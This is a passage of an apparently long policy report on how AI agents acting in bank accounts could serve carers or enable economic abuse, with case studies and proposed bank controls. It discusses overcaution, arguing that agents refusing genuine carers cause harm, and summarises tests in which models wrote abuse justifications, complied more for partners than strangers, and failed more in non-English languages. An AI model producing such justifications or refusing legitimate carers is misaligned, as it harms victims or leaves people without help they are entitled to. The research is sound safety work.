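| Benefit | The money pays for their needs | The money goes to the helper | Where payments go, though not always who benefits |
| Ending it | They can stop it themselves | Only the helper can stop it | Who can change the settings, but not what happens if they do |

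The person's ability to end the arrangement now is probably the most useful sign. Authority and agreement often date from the start, so they may not show that care has since turned into control. Whether the person has some money of their own also matters a great deal, partly because without any they may be unable to leave.

### Two gambling limits

Suppose a man has lost £900 on betting sites in a month. He asks an agent to cap his gambling payments at £20 a week, to wait 72 hours before acting on any request from him to raise the cap, and to tell his wife about any such request. In another household, a wife asks an agent to put the same cap on her husband's card, saying he has a gambling problem.

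The first man has authority over his own account, and the cap limits only his gambling. If he tells the agent to lift the cap immediately, late one night after a loss, obeying him would make the cap useless, but refusing permanently would take his money out of his control. The 72-hour wait is a fair solution because he chose it himself, it is short, and he does not need his wife's permission when it ends.

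In the second household, the agent might find payments to betting companies, which would support the wife's account of the problem but would not show that her husband had agreed to the cap. She may have good reason to worry about the rent, but he is an adult, and his gambling does not by itself give her authority over his account. She can keep her own wages where he cannot access them, and the agent can prepare the cap for him to approve in his own banking app. If he approves it freely and can lift it, this household is much like the first.

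If she asks the agent to cap his food, travel and cash withdrawals too, gambling explains the request less well. She could still have an innocent reason, since people can gamble with cash, but he should have a say in how much he needs for other things.

### The daughter who pays bills and the son who watches

A father gave his daughter his banking password when his local branch closed. She has no formal authority, but she uses an agent to pay his gas, council tax and phone bills, and he gets a monthly list of the payments. A son, by contrast, holds a registered power of attorney for his mother, who can still make her own decisions. He has an agent report each of her purchases to him, and when she spends £45 at the hairdresser, he rings to ask why.

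If the agent considered only authority, it would stop the daughter and help the son. The other signs favour the daughter. Her father asked for help, the payments cover his own bills, and he can end the arrangement by changing his password. The son sees far more than he needs, and his mother may start avoiding purchases she would have to explain.

He may still mean well. Perhaps his mother lost money to a scammer last year and asked him to keep an eye on her account. In the YouGov survey, 28% of helpers spend time spotting or preventing scams. But an alert for payments to new recipients, or for any payment over £200, would deal with most of that risk without alerting him to her payments to the hairdresser. The clearest test is whether he stops when his mother asks him to. If he carries on, he is overruling a decision she has the capacity to make.

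Letting another person see someone's spending can be care in one family and abuse in another. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Shifting the Dial* lists monitoring someone's spending through a bank account as an example of economic restriction, while Lees wants banks to offer spending notifications to a trusted person. These positions are compatible if the account holder decides who gets the notifications and can turn them off.

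### What rests on the user's word

An agent can partly check whether a user has authority over someone else's money. A registered power of attorney has a "Validated-OPG" mark on every page, and the agent could look for it in a scan. But a user could forge the mark, and an old copy would still carry it after the donor had cancelled the power. Banks can check more reliably because they ask for the original or a certified copy. A bank could then give the attorney a separate login limited to the attorney's powers, and an agent using that login would have the same limits. However, some banks do not let attorneys use their apps at all, according to a regulator's review that Lees cites.

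The agent can also see where money goes. A payment from the father's account to his gas supplier benefits him. A transfer to his daughter's account is harder to judge, because some helpers pay a bill with their own money and then reimburse themselves. A £62 transfer soon after she paid his £62 gas bill fits that pattern, while regular round sums with no matching bill are harder to explain.

The agent usually has only the user's word that the other person lacks capacity, agreed freely or has other money. Some users will lie, and others will mislead the agent without meaning to because they do not recognise their own behaviour as controlling.

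A survey that the Home Office published with Surviving Economic Abuse in June 2026 suggests how common this might be. In October 2025, Ipsos UK asked 5,094 adults whether they would consider it economic abuse if a friend's partner or former partner "controlled, or tried to control, how your friend spent their own money". Surviving Economic Abuse's *Shocking new study finds one in five young men don’t consider controlling* reports that 19% of men aged 18 to 24 answered "probably not" or "definitely not", compared with 18% of men aged 25 to 34 and between 5% and 8% of men in every older group.

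Among the youngest men, 19% did not call it economic abuse to control access to a friend's personal bank account, and 16% did not call it economic abuse to take out credit in the friend's name without consent or because the friend was too scared to refuse. The question was about the label "economic abuse", so some of these men may have thought the behaviour was wrong without calling it abuse. The survey also doesn't show that they control anyone's money. But a man who holds this view might sincerely tell an agent that he is just keeping his girlfriend's spending in order.

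An agent should therefore ask about facts rather than labels. Someone answering honestly is less likely to be wrong about "Can she change this limit herself?" than about "Is she happy with this?" But someone could lie in answer to either question, so for anything serious, the affected person, or a bank that can reach her safely, needs to confirm the answer.

### A survivor's secret account

Someone protecting herself can look dishonest. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to send £30 a week from her own wages to a new account in her name, stop paper statements, and leave the account out of the budget Daniel sees. An agent that treated secrecy as a sign of abuse would flag her as a possible abuser.

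The openness test requires a helper to be open with the person whose money they manage. Ruth is not managing Daniel's money, so the test does not require her to be open with him. He can spend as much as before, and none of his settings have changed. Banks already help customers hide their own money. Monzo, a British bank, lists hidden "pots" among the tools it has built for people affected by economic abuse. Secrecy about one's own money should therefore be treated as very weak evidence of control by itself.

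Daniel could also ask for a secret account for his wages, and the agent should treat his request the same way. The account would become a problem if he used it to avoid paying his share of the rent while Ruth covered all the bills. The Ipsos survey included this behaviour among its six examples of economic abuse.

Ruth could take the £30 from the joint account under the rule suggested earlier, which lets each holder withdraw a small amount alone. If she took everything, the signs would make it look like control, because Daniel would have less money and no say. But she might still need the money to escape, as the $6,000 example showed. An agent can use the signs to identify a request that needs a closer look, but not to determine who is afraid.

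### The harm of refusing carers

Refusing a genuine carer can also cause serious harm. One of Lees's respondents was in hospital with suicidal thoughts and gave their mother a bank card so she could pay the bills. A strict rule against shared cards would have left those bills unpaid. A carer in *Hidden Heroes* managed her father's finances for 11 months after his stroke, and said the time it took to set up a lasting power of attorney made life very difficult.

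Even formal authority does not prevent such problems. Lees found that 39% of people who had handled someone's finances through an authorised route had a bad experience doing so, most often with poorly trained staff. Many helpers also worry about being accused of taking advantage, according to LBC's *‘Hidden helpers’ supporting people struggling to manage their finances digitally*. An agent that treated helpers as suspects could put some off helping. As the earlier calculation showed, most of the people it flagged would probably be innocent.

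Strict checks can also disadvantage honest carers. One carer rang a bank's helpline, explained who she was and put her sister, the account holder, on the line to answer the security questions. The bank blocked the account because the sister had not spoken first. Had the carer pretended to be her sister, she might have had no trouble. If agents refuse every user who admits to acting for someone else, carers will learn to say that the account is theirs, which hides the most useful information they could have given the agent.

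An agent can often help with part of a task while someone confirms the rest, such as by explaining a bill or preparing a payment for the account holder to approve. If the account holder is in hospital and cannot approve anything, the bank could let a helper pay the existing landlord and energy supplier their usual amounts for a few weeks. The rent would still be paid, and the helper could not use this access to send money to themselves unless they were also the landlord.

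## How do AI models respond to controlling requests, and how could they respond?

In published tests, some AI models refused nearly every request to justify abusing a partner, and others refused almost none. These tests measured what models write, but an agent that can move money faces a harder case, because an instruction to transfer a woman's wages may not sound abusive. The best response is usually to move the user's own money as asked and wait for the owner's approval before moving anyone else's.

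### What OpenAI's rules cover

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave and how customers may use them. OpenAI calls its rules for models the Model Spec. Its core is a "chain of command" that determines which instructions a model follows when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users among the sources of instructions. If Daniel is the user, Ruth is none of these, so she could not tell his agent to stop. Any protection she has must come from limits on what the agent may do for him.

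The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires a model that fills in the details of a vague instruction to carefully control real-world side effects. The model must also consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. If Daniel says "sort out the cards", the agent should therefore check which cards he means. Such questions guard against misunderstanding the user, but they don't address cases where an abuser's instruction is already clear.

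The rules for customers are more relevant to economic abuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, ban threats, intimidation and harassment. They also ban the "compromise, or breach of another's system or property", which could cover using a wife's banking login without her permission. ConductAtlas, a policy tracker, reports in *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026) that an edit in June 2026 left the substance unchanged. The text it reproduces also bans fraud, impersonation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and automating high-stakes decisions about finance and credit without human review.

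None of these items names economic abuse, and they fit fraud better than control. If Daniel had an agent approve or refuse each of Ruth's purchases, for example, he might argue that he was the human reviewer.

OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* requires users to be at least 18 and prohibits them from using the agent to deceive others for financial gain or to impersonate someone without consent or legal right. These rules would prohibit having the agent apply for a loan as Ruth. They would not clearly prohibit having it lower the limit on her card through Daniel's own login, since he would not be impersonating anyone. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* also lists separate terms for ChatGPT Wallet and for financial services.

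A ban has little effect unless OpenAI can detect a breach. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI writes that it assumes the best of its users, but that it acts when it detects someone trying to plan or carry out violence, and may revoke their access. Daniel could control Ruth's money for years without typing anything violent.

OpenAI has also published tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests cover text-only exchanges, so the scores do not measure how the models behave when they can use someone's accounts. The company plans to add agentic settings.

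### When a user asks a model to justify abuse

*Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises an experiment on coercive control that Kim ran with other researchers. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini on four scenarios they had written, which included verbal abuse, material for making a partner doubt her own memory, and tampering with the answers she gets from an AI system. The models did not always keep refusing over longer exchanges. The summary describes risk factors but gives no rates, so it is evidence that such failures happen, not of how often.

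*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, is the best source for rates. The researchers asked six AI systems to write a short message, in the abuser's voice, justifying digital abuse of a woman. They combined four kinds of abuse (misusing intimate images, tracking and monitoring, persistent sexual harassment, and threats) with different relationships, histories of consent and levels of resistance from the victim. This produced 320 scenarios, each worded five ways, for a total of 1,600 requests per system. The researchers sent all the requests on 21 December 2025.

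A reply that gave a warning and then the justification counted as a failure, because the user still got the text. Two people coded 240 replies by hand and agreed closely. A trained classifier then labelled about 85% of all replies, and people checked the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6% of the requests and ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1%. Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1%, but they were capable of refusing more. When the researchers put a short notice before each request stating that the output would be judged under the EU's directive on violence against women, all six systems refused almost all of them.

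The systems admitted the harm when the researchers pointed it out, but ChatGPT and Claude repeated at least 96% of their failures when given the same requests in new sessions. Arguing with Daniel's agent would not fix it, even if Ruth had the chance, so the developer would have to change its default behavior.

ChatGPT and Claude, the two stricter systems, complied more often when the victim was the abuser's partner than when the victim was a stranger. ChatGPT complied with 19.1% of requests about a long-term partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger. Claude complied with 30 of 320 requests about a wife or live-in partner and 1 of 320 about a female stranger.

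Lyu and colleagues then tested 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the words for the victim. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often, and Claude 10.8 times as often, when those words described a partner. The pairs came mainly from scenarios that had already produced failures, so the ratios do not apply to requests in general. Still, the larger set showed a difference in the same direction, which is worrying for economic abuse because the victim is usually someone close to the abuser.

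Claude also failed most often on tracking and monitoring requests, complying with 9.25% of them, compared with less than 2% for each of the other kinds of abuse. Reading a partner's transactions is similar, and a model might likewise misclassify it as care, though this is a guess because the study did not include financial abuse.

These refusal rates may not hold for agents. Every request in the study described abusive conduct and asked the model to defend it. Daniel doesn't need a defence to get a card limit lowered, and a model that refused 97% of the test requests might lower the limit without question. Claude complied 29 times when the woman had shown only implicit discomfort, but only once when she had taken defensive action such as blocking the man or consulting a lawyer. An agent changing a card limit would rarely see evidence of either. However, it may be able to see whose name is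 on an account, which none of the tested systems could.

### When the controlled woman is the user

*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), by the same three researchers, tests the opposite situation. The user is a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone, and she asks for help with a letter that apologises for resisting and promises to share her location. The researchers varied the boyfriend's reason, his distress and the language, and collected 3,528 replies from seven models in June 2026. They scored whether each model declined to write the letter and, separately, whether it described the tracking as control, challenged the woman's self-blame and affirmed her right to privacy.

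GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined controlling requests in all nine languages tested. The other five models together declined 70% of the time in English, 36% in Hindi and 20% in Chinese. DeepSeek's model declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese. A developer that tested its agent only in English could miss most of the failures.

The boyfriend's reason for the tracking also affected the replies in some languages. In Hindi, the same five models described the tracking as control in 83% of replies when he said he wanted to keep her safe, but in only 40% when the woman explained that a former girlfriend had cheated on him. In English, the reason made no reliable difference. Users will often give an agent a reason for their instructions too, and a sympathetic one could make it harder for a model to recognise control.

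Chang and colleagues treat declining to write the letter as the best outcome, which is debatable. A woman who is afraid of what her boyfriend will do tonight may need to placate him until she can leave, and if the model refuses, she has to write the letter alone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally consult survivors. A better reply might help her write a brief, safe message and tell her where to get confidential advice.

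Models often give poor advice to survivors of technology-facilitated abuse. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), experts rated four models' answers to survivors' questions. They judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out a critical safety warning. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old, so newer ones may do better.

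In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the chatbot replies they checked by hand for accuracy. Advice that suits an ordinary hacking victim, such as changing a password, can alert an abuser or destroy evidence. An agent could do more damage than a chatbot because it might change the password itself before the victim has thought about how the abuser would react.

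### What agent benchmarks test

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring how an agent behaves. Tan and colleagues say existing benchmarks focus on cybercrime, fraud and broad misuse of tools. Their own benchmark covers manipulation between people. Half of its 110 requests come from someone trying to manipulate another person, and half come from someone seeking protection.

A small model running on a local computer gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests. A general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 60%. The result depends heavily on which AI judge is used, since scoring by a second judge gave 36% instead of 69%.

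The benchmark includes what the researchers call financial grooming, such as making an urgent plea for money seem reasonable. This is close to exploitation, but the victim would still send the money herself. The agent's tools were all simulated, and the judges scored its written replies. The results therefore do not show whether an agent would empty a partner's account when told to.

A benchmark for economic abuse could give the agent a simulated bank with named account holders, then present the same instruction in two settings. In one, a man in hospital has authorised his sister to pay his rent from his account. In the other, nobody has asked for his permission. Researchers would record whether money moved, regardless of what the agent wrote. They would also count refusing the authorised sister as an error, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

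The researchers should also vary the relationship and the language, since both affected how models responded in conversation. They would need survivors and carers to help write the tasks, because a test that contained only obvious theft would leave out most of the difficult cases.

### Five responses to one request

Suppose Daniel and Ruth each have their own bank account. Ruth once gave Daniel her password so that he could pay a bill, and his agent has stored it. He now tells the agent to move £600 from each of their accounts into a savings account in his name every payday. He says they are saving for a house.

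| Response | What the agent does | If Ruth wants to save this way | If Ruth has not agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question | Asks whether Ruth can withdraw from the savings account | Daniel may realise that she can't, and change the plan | He can lie, and she loses £600 a month |
| Do only his part | Moves his £600 | She sends her own £600 | She keeps her money |
| Suggest a shared arrangement | Proposes savings in both names, with each of them paying in | They spend some time setting it up | He can ignore the idea or press her to join |
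| Require her confirmation | Asks the bank to seek Ruth's approval for her £600 | She approves it in her own app | She finds out and can refuse, unless she is afraid to |
| Decline | Moves nothing | They have to make both transfers themselves | The agent takes nothing, but Daniel still has her password |

Asking the user a question is the least intrusive response, and it helps most when they have made an honest mistake. Daniel may have opened the savings account in his own name because it took only five minutes. Asking whether Ruth can withdraw the money draws his attention to the problem without accusing him. But his answer can't replace her consent. Under the graded rule set out earlier, spending money that is hers alone requires the bank to get her consent directly.

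The agent should therefore combine several of these responses. It can move Daniel's £600 at once, tell him that Ruth has to approve her share, and mention that a joint savings account would let them both see the balance. If they have agreed on the plan, Ruth only has to approve the transfer once. If they haven't, her money doesn't move, and Daniel can still save as much of his own as he likes.

The stored password could defeat this arrangement, because an agent that can sign in as Ruth may also be able to approve its own request, and the bank would record the approval as hers. The agent should refuse to use a login that isn't its user's, and the bank should send the approval request to a device the agent cannot operate. Ruth could still approve under threat, as with coerced debt, so confirmation would do more to prevent secret transfers than forced ones.

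Declining the whole request makes sense when no part of it is harmless. If Ruth had already refused and Daniel told the agent to take the £600 anyway or hide the transfer from her, the agent should do neither and say briefly that it cannot move money from another person's account without their approval. A lecture about abuse would not help Ruth, and it might lead Daniel to conclude that she had complained about him.

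The same approach suits some of the other requests in this report. If Daniel wants a list of everything Ruth buys from the joint account, the agent could give him monthly totals for groceries and bills, which are enough for a budget. If he wants a loan in her name, it could help him apply in his own. Doing only his part doesn't work when he wants a card limit on his own credit account, because all the credit is his. In that case, the agent has to rely on giving Ruth advance notice.

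The agent should also recognise when nobody else needs to be involved, as when Ruth moves her own wages into an account in her name. If it suggested a joint account and invited Daniel, it could reveal to him that she was preparing to leave. An agent should never contact someone just because they are its user's partner.

### Can an agent judge a relationship?

An AI model usually can't tell whether Daniel is being controlling. People struggle with this too, as the moderate agreement among the human raters in Tan and colleagues' study showed. If a model had to decide, it would probably be wrong often, and its error rate might depend on the language Daniel used.

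This is a good argument against asking the agent to diagnose abuse, but most of the five responses don't require it to. In the savings example, the agent only has to check whether one of the accounts is Ruth's and whether she has approved the transfer. It would treat a loving husband and an abusive one the same way, without accusing either.

The objection is stronger when money is shared. If both wages go into a joint account, the agent cannot easily separate Daniel's part from Ruth's. It would then do better to follow the fixed limit on joint withdrawals suggested earlier than to guess who deserves the money. The limit will sometimes be wrong for a particular couple, but they can know it in advance without having to predict how an agent will judge their marriage.

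### What if the user lies?

An abuser can lie in answer to any question, and a practised one may sound more convincing than an honest carer who is tired and vague. He could also learn from repeated questions which answers the agent accepts. The results on the boyfriend's reasons suggest that a more convincing explanation might change how some models treat the same conduct.

Developers should therefore limit what an agent will do on the basis of a user's answer. Depending on Daniel's answer, the agent could change how it handles his own £600, for example by sending it to a joint account, but it should not release Ruth's £600, however plausible he sounds. The agent could accept an answer as true where a lie would do little damage, such as when he asks it to explain a household bill.

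This rule would sometimes frustrate honest people, such as a woman whose husband is in hospital and wants her to pay the rent from his account. She would need the limited bank access for helpers suggested earlier, so how well the rule works depends on the bank's process for emergencies.

### Does refusal just move the abuse elsewhere?

Lyu and colleagues argue that a user who meets a refusal can switch to another provider, so the most permissive widely available system sets the real level of protection. Their results support this for text, since four of the six systems refused almost nothing. A man who was refused a message justifying his behaviour needed only to try another system. They call for shared minimum standards across providers.

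Every agent that takes money from Ruth's account has to go through her bank, so if the bank requires her approval for a new recipient, Daniel can't avoid that by switching agents. A single developer's refusal protects her much less, because Daniel still has her password and could make the transfer by hand in a couple of minutes.

Refusing would do more to prevent constant monitoring than to prevent a single transfer, because monitoring takes far more effort by hand. If Daniel's agent refuses and the alternatives are inconvenient, he may monitor her less. None of the studies here measured whether people give up after a refusal, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

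The risk that abusers will simply go elsewhere is a stronger argument against broad refusals than against narrow ones. If an agent refused everyone who mentioned a partner's money, it would mostly affect carers and ordinary couples, while a determined abuser would find another way. Declining only the part of a request that is someone else's to decide would inconvenience an honest couple very little, so it could be worthwhile even if it stops only a minority of abusers.

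## Do banks' safeguards against economic abuse work when an agent is acting?

Some of banks' safeguards against economic abuse would work less well if an AI agent were acting, because they depend on watching or talking to whoever is using the account. Others, such as a setting that lets a woman hide abusive messages, would work about as well as they do now. No published study appears to have tested any of these measures against an agent, so these conclusions are inferred from how each one works.

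### What banks promise and what they do

The main British standard is a voluntary code that the trade body UK Finance first published in 2018. The third version, UK Finance's *Financial Abuse Code* (2025), brings it into line with the FCA's Consumer Duty. Signatories promise to train staff to spot abuse, encourage customers to disclose it, spare them from repeating their story, and help them regain control of their money. Eight more lenders signed in January 2026, according to Mortgage Solutions (2026), bringing the total to 33 firms with 49 brands by UK Finance's count. The new signatories had until 1 November 2026 to comply fully.

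Regulation Tomorrow, a financial regulation blog, describes the code as principles-based guidance that each firm decides how to apply proportionately. Two banks could therefore both comply and still treat the same customer differently.

Garrett's *Good practice guide for financial services*, written for Surviving Economic Abuse, collects measures already in use. The figures in the table come from the guide, except for the Australian penalties, which Royal and colleagues report.

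| Measure in use | What it depends on | Evidence of use or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist team (Lloyds, since 2019) | The customer discloses abuse or staff suspect it | Over 17,000 calls and 4,700 customers in a year |
| Private rooms in branches, called Safe Spaces | She can get to a branch alone | More than 1,000 branches take part |
| Disclosure tool that leaves no trace in the app's chat history (Monzo) | She can use the app unobserved | No figures |
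| Economic Abuse Evidence Form | A debt adviser completes it | Decisions took 13 days on average, against 63 without it |
| Hidden payment references (Starling) | The recipient switches the setting on | No figures |
| Filter on abusive references (Commonwealth Bank of Australia) | The bank recognises the words | The filter has blocked nearly one million payments |
| Penalties for abusive references (Australian banks) | The bank can show what its customer did | Banks warned, suspended or removed 3,000 customers |

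Most of these figures show how much people use a measure, not whether it makes them safer. The evidence form is the closest to having a measured effect, but requests with a form may have differed in other ways from those without one. A fast decision can also be a refusal, and Which? reports an estimate by Surviving Economic Abuse that only one in four requests to write off debt succeeds.

Many people never get this help. In the United States, *What banks should know about serving domestic violence survivors* (Ribnick, 2026) cites a claim that 75% of survivors never ask their bank for it. In the UK, Surviving Economic Abuse's *Shifting the Dial* cites a 2022 FCA survey in which 4.1% of adults, equivalent to 2.2 million people, reported financial abuse in the previous five years. About 200,000 of them had tried to explain the abuse to a financial firm that did not understand.

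### Separate and hidden accounts

Some banks now let one holder leave a joint account without the other's agreement. In *Shifting the Dial*, a bank employee says the bank changed its terms so that it could remove a customer from a joint account on one signature if staff suspected abuse. Removal could protect the customer from later overdrafts, but she might lose access to the balance unless the bank divided it first.

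Several banks also offer sort codes that do not reveal where the customer's branch is. Some let survivors open accounts without the usual identity documents, which an abuser may have taken.

A separate account works as well against an agent as against a person. If Ruth's wages go into an account in her name and Daniel has no login for it, his agent cannot view the account or move the money. But he may be able to get the login if he controls her phone or email.

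### Abusive messages and penalties for sending them

Some abusers write threats in the reference field of a bank transfer when they cannot reach a former partner any other way. Starling Bank now lets customers hide payment references without telling the bank why. It built the setting after a survivor received abusive references with court-ordered child maintenance. She could not block the payments because her children needed the money.

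Filters that look for particular words miss a good deal of abuse. A survivor in Royal and colleagues' project complained about messages from her former partner, and his bank replied that its algorithms had not picked them up. The algorithms look for swear words and threats, but his messages were personal to her. LBC's *Fifth of young men ‘do not consider controlling someone’s spending to be abuse’* reported in June 2026 that British banks were rolling out technology to detect and prevent abusive references, but gave no results.

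A word filter would miss the same kinds of message if an agent wrote them. Commonwealth Bank's machine-learning model should work better, because it also considers the value, frequency and speed of payments. Starling's setting should work as well as before, because it operates in the recipient's app.

Australian banks also penalise abusers. The Conversation's *Banks put family violence perpetrators on notice* reports that National Australia Bank and Commonwealth Bank agreed to make financial abuse a ground for suspending or closing accounts. Royal and colleagues report that, at two Australian banks, 90% of customers who received a warning letter about abusive payment references stopped sending such references.

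That result is encouraging, although some of these customers may have continued the abuse in other ways. It also covers only messages that bank staff can read, and there seem to be no comparable figures for customers who drain a joint account or lower a partner's card limit. The threat of closure may not deter many people yet, since Insurance Business reports that only 25% of respondents to an Australian survey knew that businesses were acting against financial abuse.

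British banks have less freedom to close accounts. According to Garrett, UK Finance is proposing that the government change 2015 regulations to let banks close the basic account of a customer who is harming someone else.

### Why banks rarely confront abusers

*Shifting the Dial*, published in October 2023, drew on interviews with nine professionals from banks, building societies and mortgage lenders, and a focus group with 14 more from finance and related sectors. It examined how firms could detect abusers, disrupt their abuse and hold them to account. None of the organisations had procedures or guidance specifically about abusers.

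Staff had ways to notice victims. One interviewee looked for wages that went straight to another account and came back in small amounts, and for customers who needed someone's help to answer their own security questions. Another had looked for patterns of abuse in transaction data and found this "incredibly difficult" because abuse takes so many forms.

Interviewees were also unsure what to do once they suspected abuse. One described a referral about a customer who sounded upset and wanted to transfer money to her partner, who was shouting in the background. Calling her back to ask whether she really wanted to make the payment could have put her in more danger, because he might still have been there.

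The researchers recommend starting with small steps and focusing, as fraud teams do, on abusive acts rather than the people who commit them. This is good advice for dealing with agents because a bank can restrict what an agent does to someone else's card without first deciding that its user is an abuser.

### The two interventions survivors chose

Royal and colleagues' project, *Designing Out Economic Abuse*, ran from January to June 2025 and aimed to prevent harm rather than respond to it. Six survivors and six banking professionals from five banks reviewed existing evidence and rewrote illustrated stories of abuse to give them better endings. They then designed their own interventions and checked whether an abuser could misuse them. The survivors voted on eight of these ideas, and the researchers merged the four most popular into two.

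Under one proposed safeguard, a bank would learn of abuse either from the customer or by using software to detect suspicious patterns in her account. A person would check anything the software detected, and specialist staff would then offer the customer help suited to her circumstances.

The other would change how joint accounts work. In cases of abuse, the bank's terms would let it split the balance, treating the holders like "tenants in common", who own separate shares of a home. Customers could also require both holders' consent for large withdrawals, and the bank would give everyone who opened a joint account information about economic abuse.

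In the project's illustration, either holder can split the account at any time, sending half the balance to each holder's own account. If Ruth did this with the $6,000 in the earlier example, she would get $3,000 without asking Daniel. This would also work if Daniel had an agent, as long as she split the account before the agent emptied it. But it would not help her if her half went to an account he controlled.

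These ideas are untested. Most of the survivors already worked with Surviving Economic Abuse, so they may have known more about banks than other survivors do. The researchers accept that some ideas might need changes in the law.

The bankers described legal limits on what they can do now. A bank has duties to both holders of a joint product, and mortgages have extra legal protection. Rules on fraud, data, payments and consumer credit also restrict banks. Staff may also be unable to "recommend and advise", even when a survivor needs guidance. Some banks use what one participant called "wiggle room" to help anyway, but they do not publicise it because they fear false claims, so survivors may not know to ask.

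### Conversations with staff

Banking apps have already removed many chances for staff to notice the warning signs described earlier, and agents could remove more by handling tasks that people still phone the bank about. If an agent makes the call, as some reportedly have, staff don't hear Daniel or Ruth.

Talking to bank staff can still help if the affected person contacts them or they can reach her safely. A disabled survivor in the design project said that talking to someone in a branch had "literally saved" her several times. But access to staff is getting worse. The Paypers' *HM Treasury to legislate on face-to-face banking access* reports that 79.6% of the UK population lived within three miles of a branch of a larger bank or building society in 2025, down from 87% in 2022. In a 2024 survey, 26% of consumers found it difficult or impossible to reach the right person with a query. The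 government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to protect face-to-face banking, but it has not yet defined reasonable access.

### Pauses and warnings before a payment

A pause before a payment, like Starling's scam questions, helps only if the person who reconsiders is the one at risk. If Daniel has told his agent to move Ruth's wages, he has no reason to change his mind, and the agent can finish the transfer when the pause ends. The pause protects Ruth only if the bank uses the time to tell her about the payment.

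Garrett proposes a discreet prompt, similar to a fraud warning, that asks customers whether they are making a payment willingly and offers help. If an agent is making the payment, it might dismiss the prompt or pass it to its user, who could be the abuser. The bank would therefore need to show the prompt to the account holder on a device that the agent cannot operate, though the abuser might still be watching.

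### Typing signals and unusual-activity alerts

Some banks compare the device, typing and swiping in each session with the customer's usual habits. This can expose a thief, and might expose a partner who types differently from the account holder. An agent's behaviour would probably resemble neither partner's. If the bank detected the agent, it would learn that software was using the account, but not who had instructed it. Detecting agents would also become less useful as more customers started using them. An agent on an approved data connection does not type or swipe.

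Participants in the design project suggested that changes in how often someone checks an account might be a sign of coercion. Such changes would be hard to interpret if an agent checked the account many times a day.

Unusual-activity alerts can miss abuse that involves repeated payments to the same person. A banking professional in the project explained that banks are suspicious of the first payment to a new recipient but less so with each later one. In an abusive relationship, repeated payments to one person can mean that the abuser's control is growing. If an agent moved part of Ruth's wages to Daniel every payday, the transfers would soon look normal to the bank.

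Fraud checks also look for someone taking money without a right to it. Parliament of Australia's *Financial providers* reports the bank ANZ as saying that abusers are often legally entitled to the funds, for example through a joint account. An alert sent to Ruth for every large withdrawal would avoid both problems, because the bank would not have to decide whether the withdrawal was unusual or dishonest. The alert would work whether or not Daniel used an agent, as long as neither he nor the agent could turn it off or read it before Ruth did.

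### Controls that banks could add

Banks could label every action an agent takes, so that Ruth would see "card limit lowered by Daniel's agent" instead of just the new limit. This would require the separate agent credentials suggested earlier, because an agent that signed in with Ruth's password would leave no label. Banks should therefore not treat an unlabelled action as proof that the customer acted in person. Labels could also reveal to Daniel that Ruth had connected a debt adviser's agent to the joint account, so specialist staff would need to be able to hide them.

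A stronger control would stop agents from changing another person's access. An agent could not remove another account holder, cancel or limit another person's card, change their contact details or turn off their alerts. If Ruth's card was on Daniel's own credit account, his agent could prepare a lower limit for him to confirm in his banking app, and Ruth would still get the notice suggested earlier. This rule would interfere little with ordinary budgeting. It would mainly burden people who rely on agents because of a disability, so bank staff should be able to make the change for them. Everyone should still be able to have an agent freeze their own card.

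Blocking agents would not stop an abuser from using the app himself. The Conversation describes an Australian woman, Ella, who repeatedly discovered while buying groceries or petrol that her partner had cancelled her card or lowered its limit. A delay with the advance notice suggested earlier could have helped her, because it would also apply to changes made by hand.

Garrett proposes flexible cooling-off periods for people experiencing economic abuse. One of the few examples in use is a New South Wales scheme that passes abusive payment references to the police and gives survivors 24 hours to change their minds. Delaying a customer who wants to cut off another person is riskier, because that person may be an abuser, so staff would have to be able to waive the delay. Bankers in the design project also warned that extra steps could burden couples in healthy relationships, so banks should limit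 delays to changes that cut off somebody else.

The hardest control to design is a way to remove an agent without alerting the person who connected it. Suppose Ruth finds that Daniel has connected one to her own account. The bank could list all connected agents and signed-in devices on one page and let her remove any of them. But Daniel's agent would stop working immediately, and he might guess why. A generic error message, like the one in the Australian data-sharing scheme, would hide the reason, but he could still tell that the agent had lost access.

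A less conspicuous method would be for banks to make all customers' agent connections expire regularly. Ruth could ask staff to let Daniel's connection end on its normal date and then refuse to renew it, again with a generic error. He could keep watching her spending until then, so she would have to choose between stopping the monitoring now and hiding that she had found it. A specialist could explain the risks, but the decision should be hers. Blocking his access to a joint account would be harder, because he would normally be entitled to connect an agent to it.

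The page that lists connected agents would need protection too. Participants in Royal and colleagues' project designed a "safe mode" for online banking, which shows the full account only after a stricter identity check, while the ordinary login shows only what the customer has chosen to leave visible. Banks could show the list of agents only in safe mode. This would help if Daniel knew Ruth's passcode, but not if he could also pass the stricter check or force her to open safe mode.

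### Surveillance and closing the wrong account

Some proposals would require banks to watch their customers much more closely. Participants in the design project suggested analysing phone calls for stressed voices or another person in the background. A financial technology specialist interviewed for Surviving Economic Abuse's study thought banks could compare social media with transactions to build evidence, though privacy law might prevent it.

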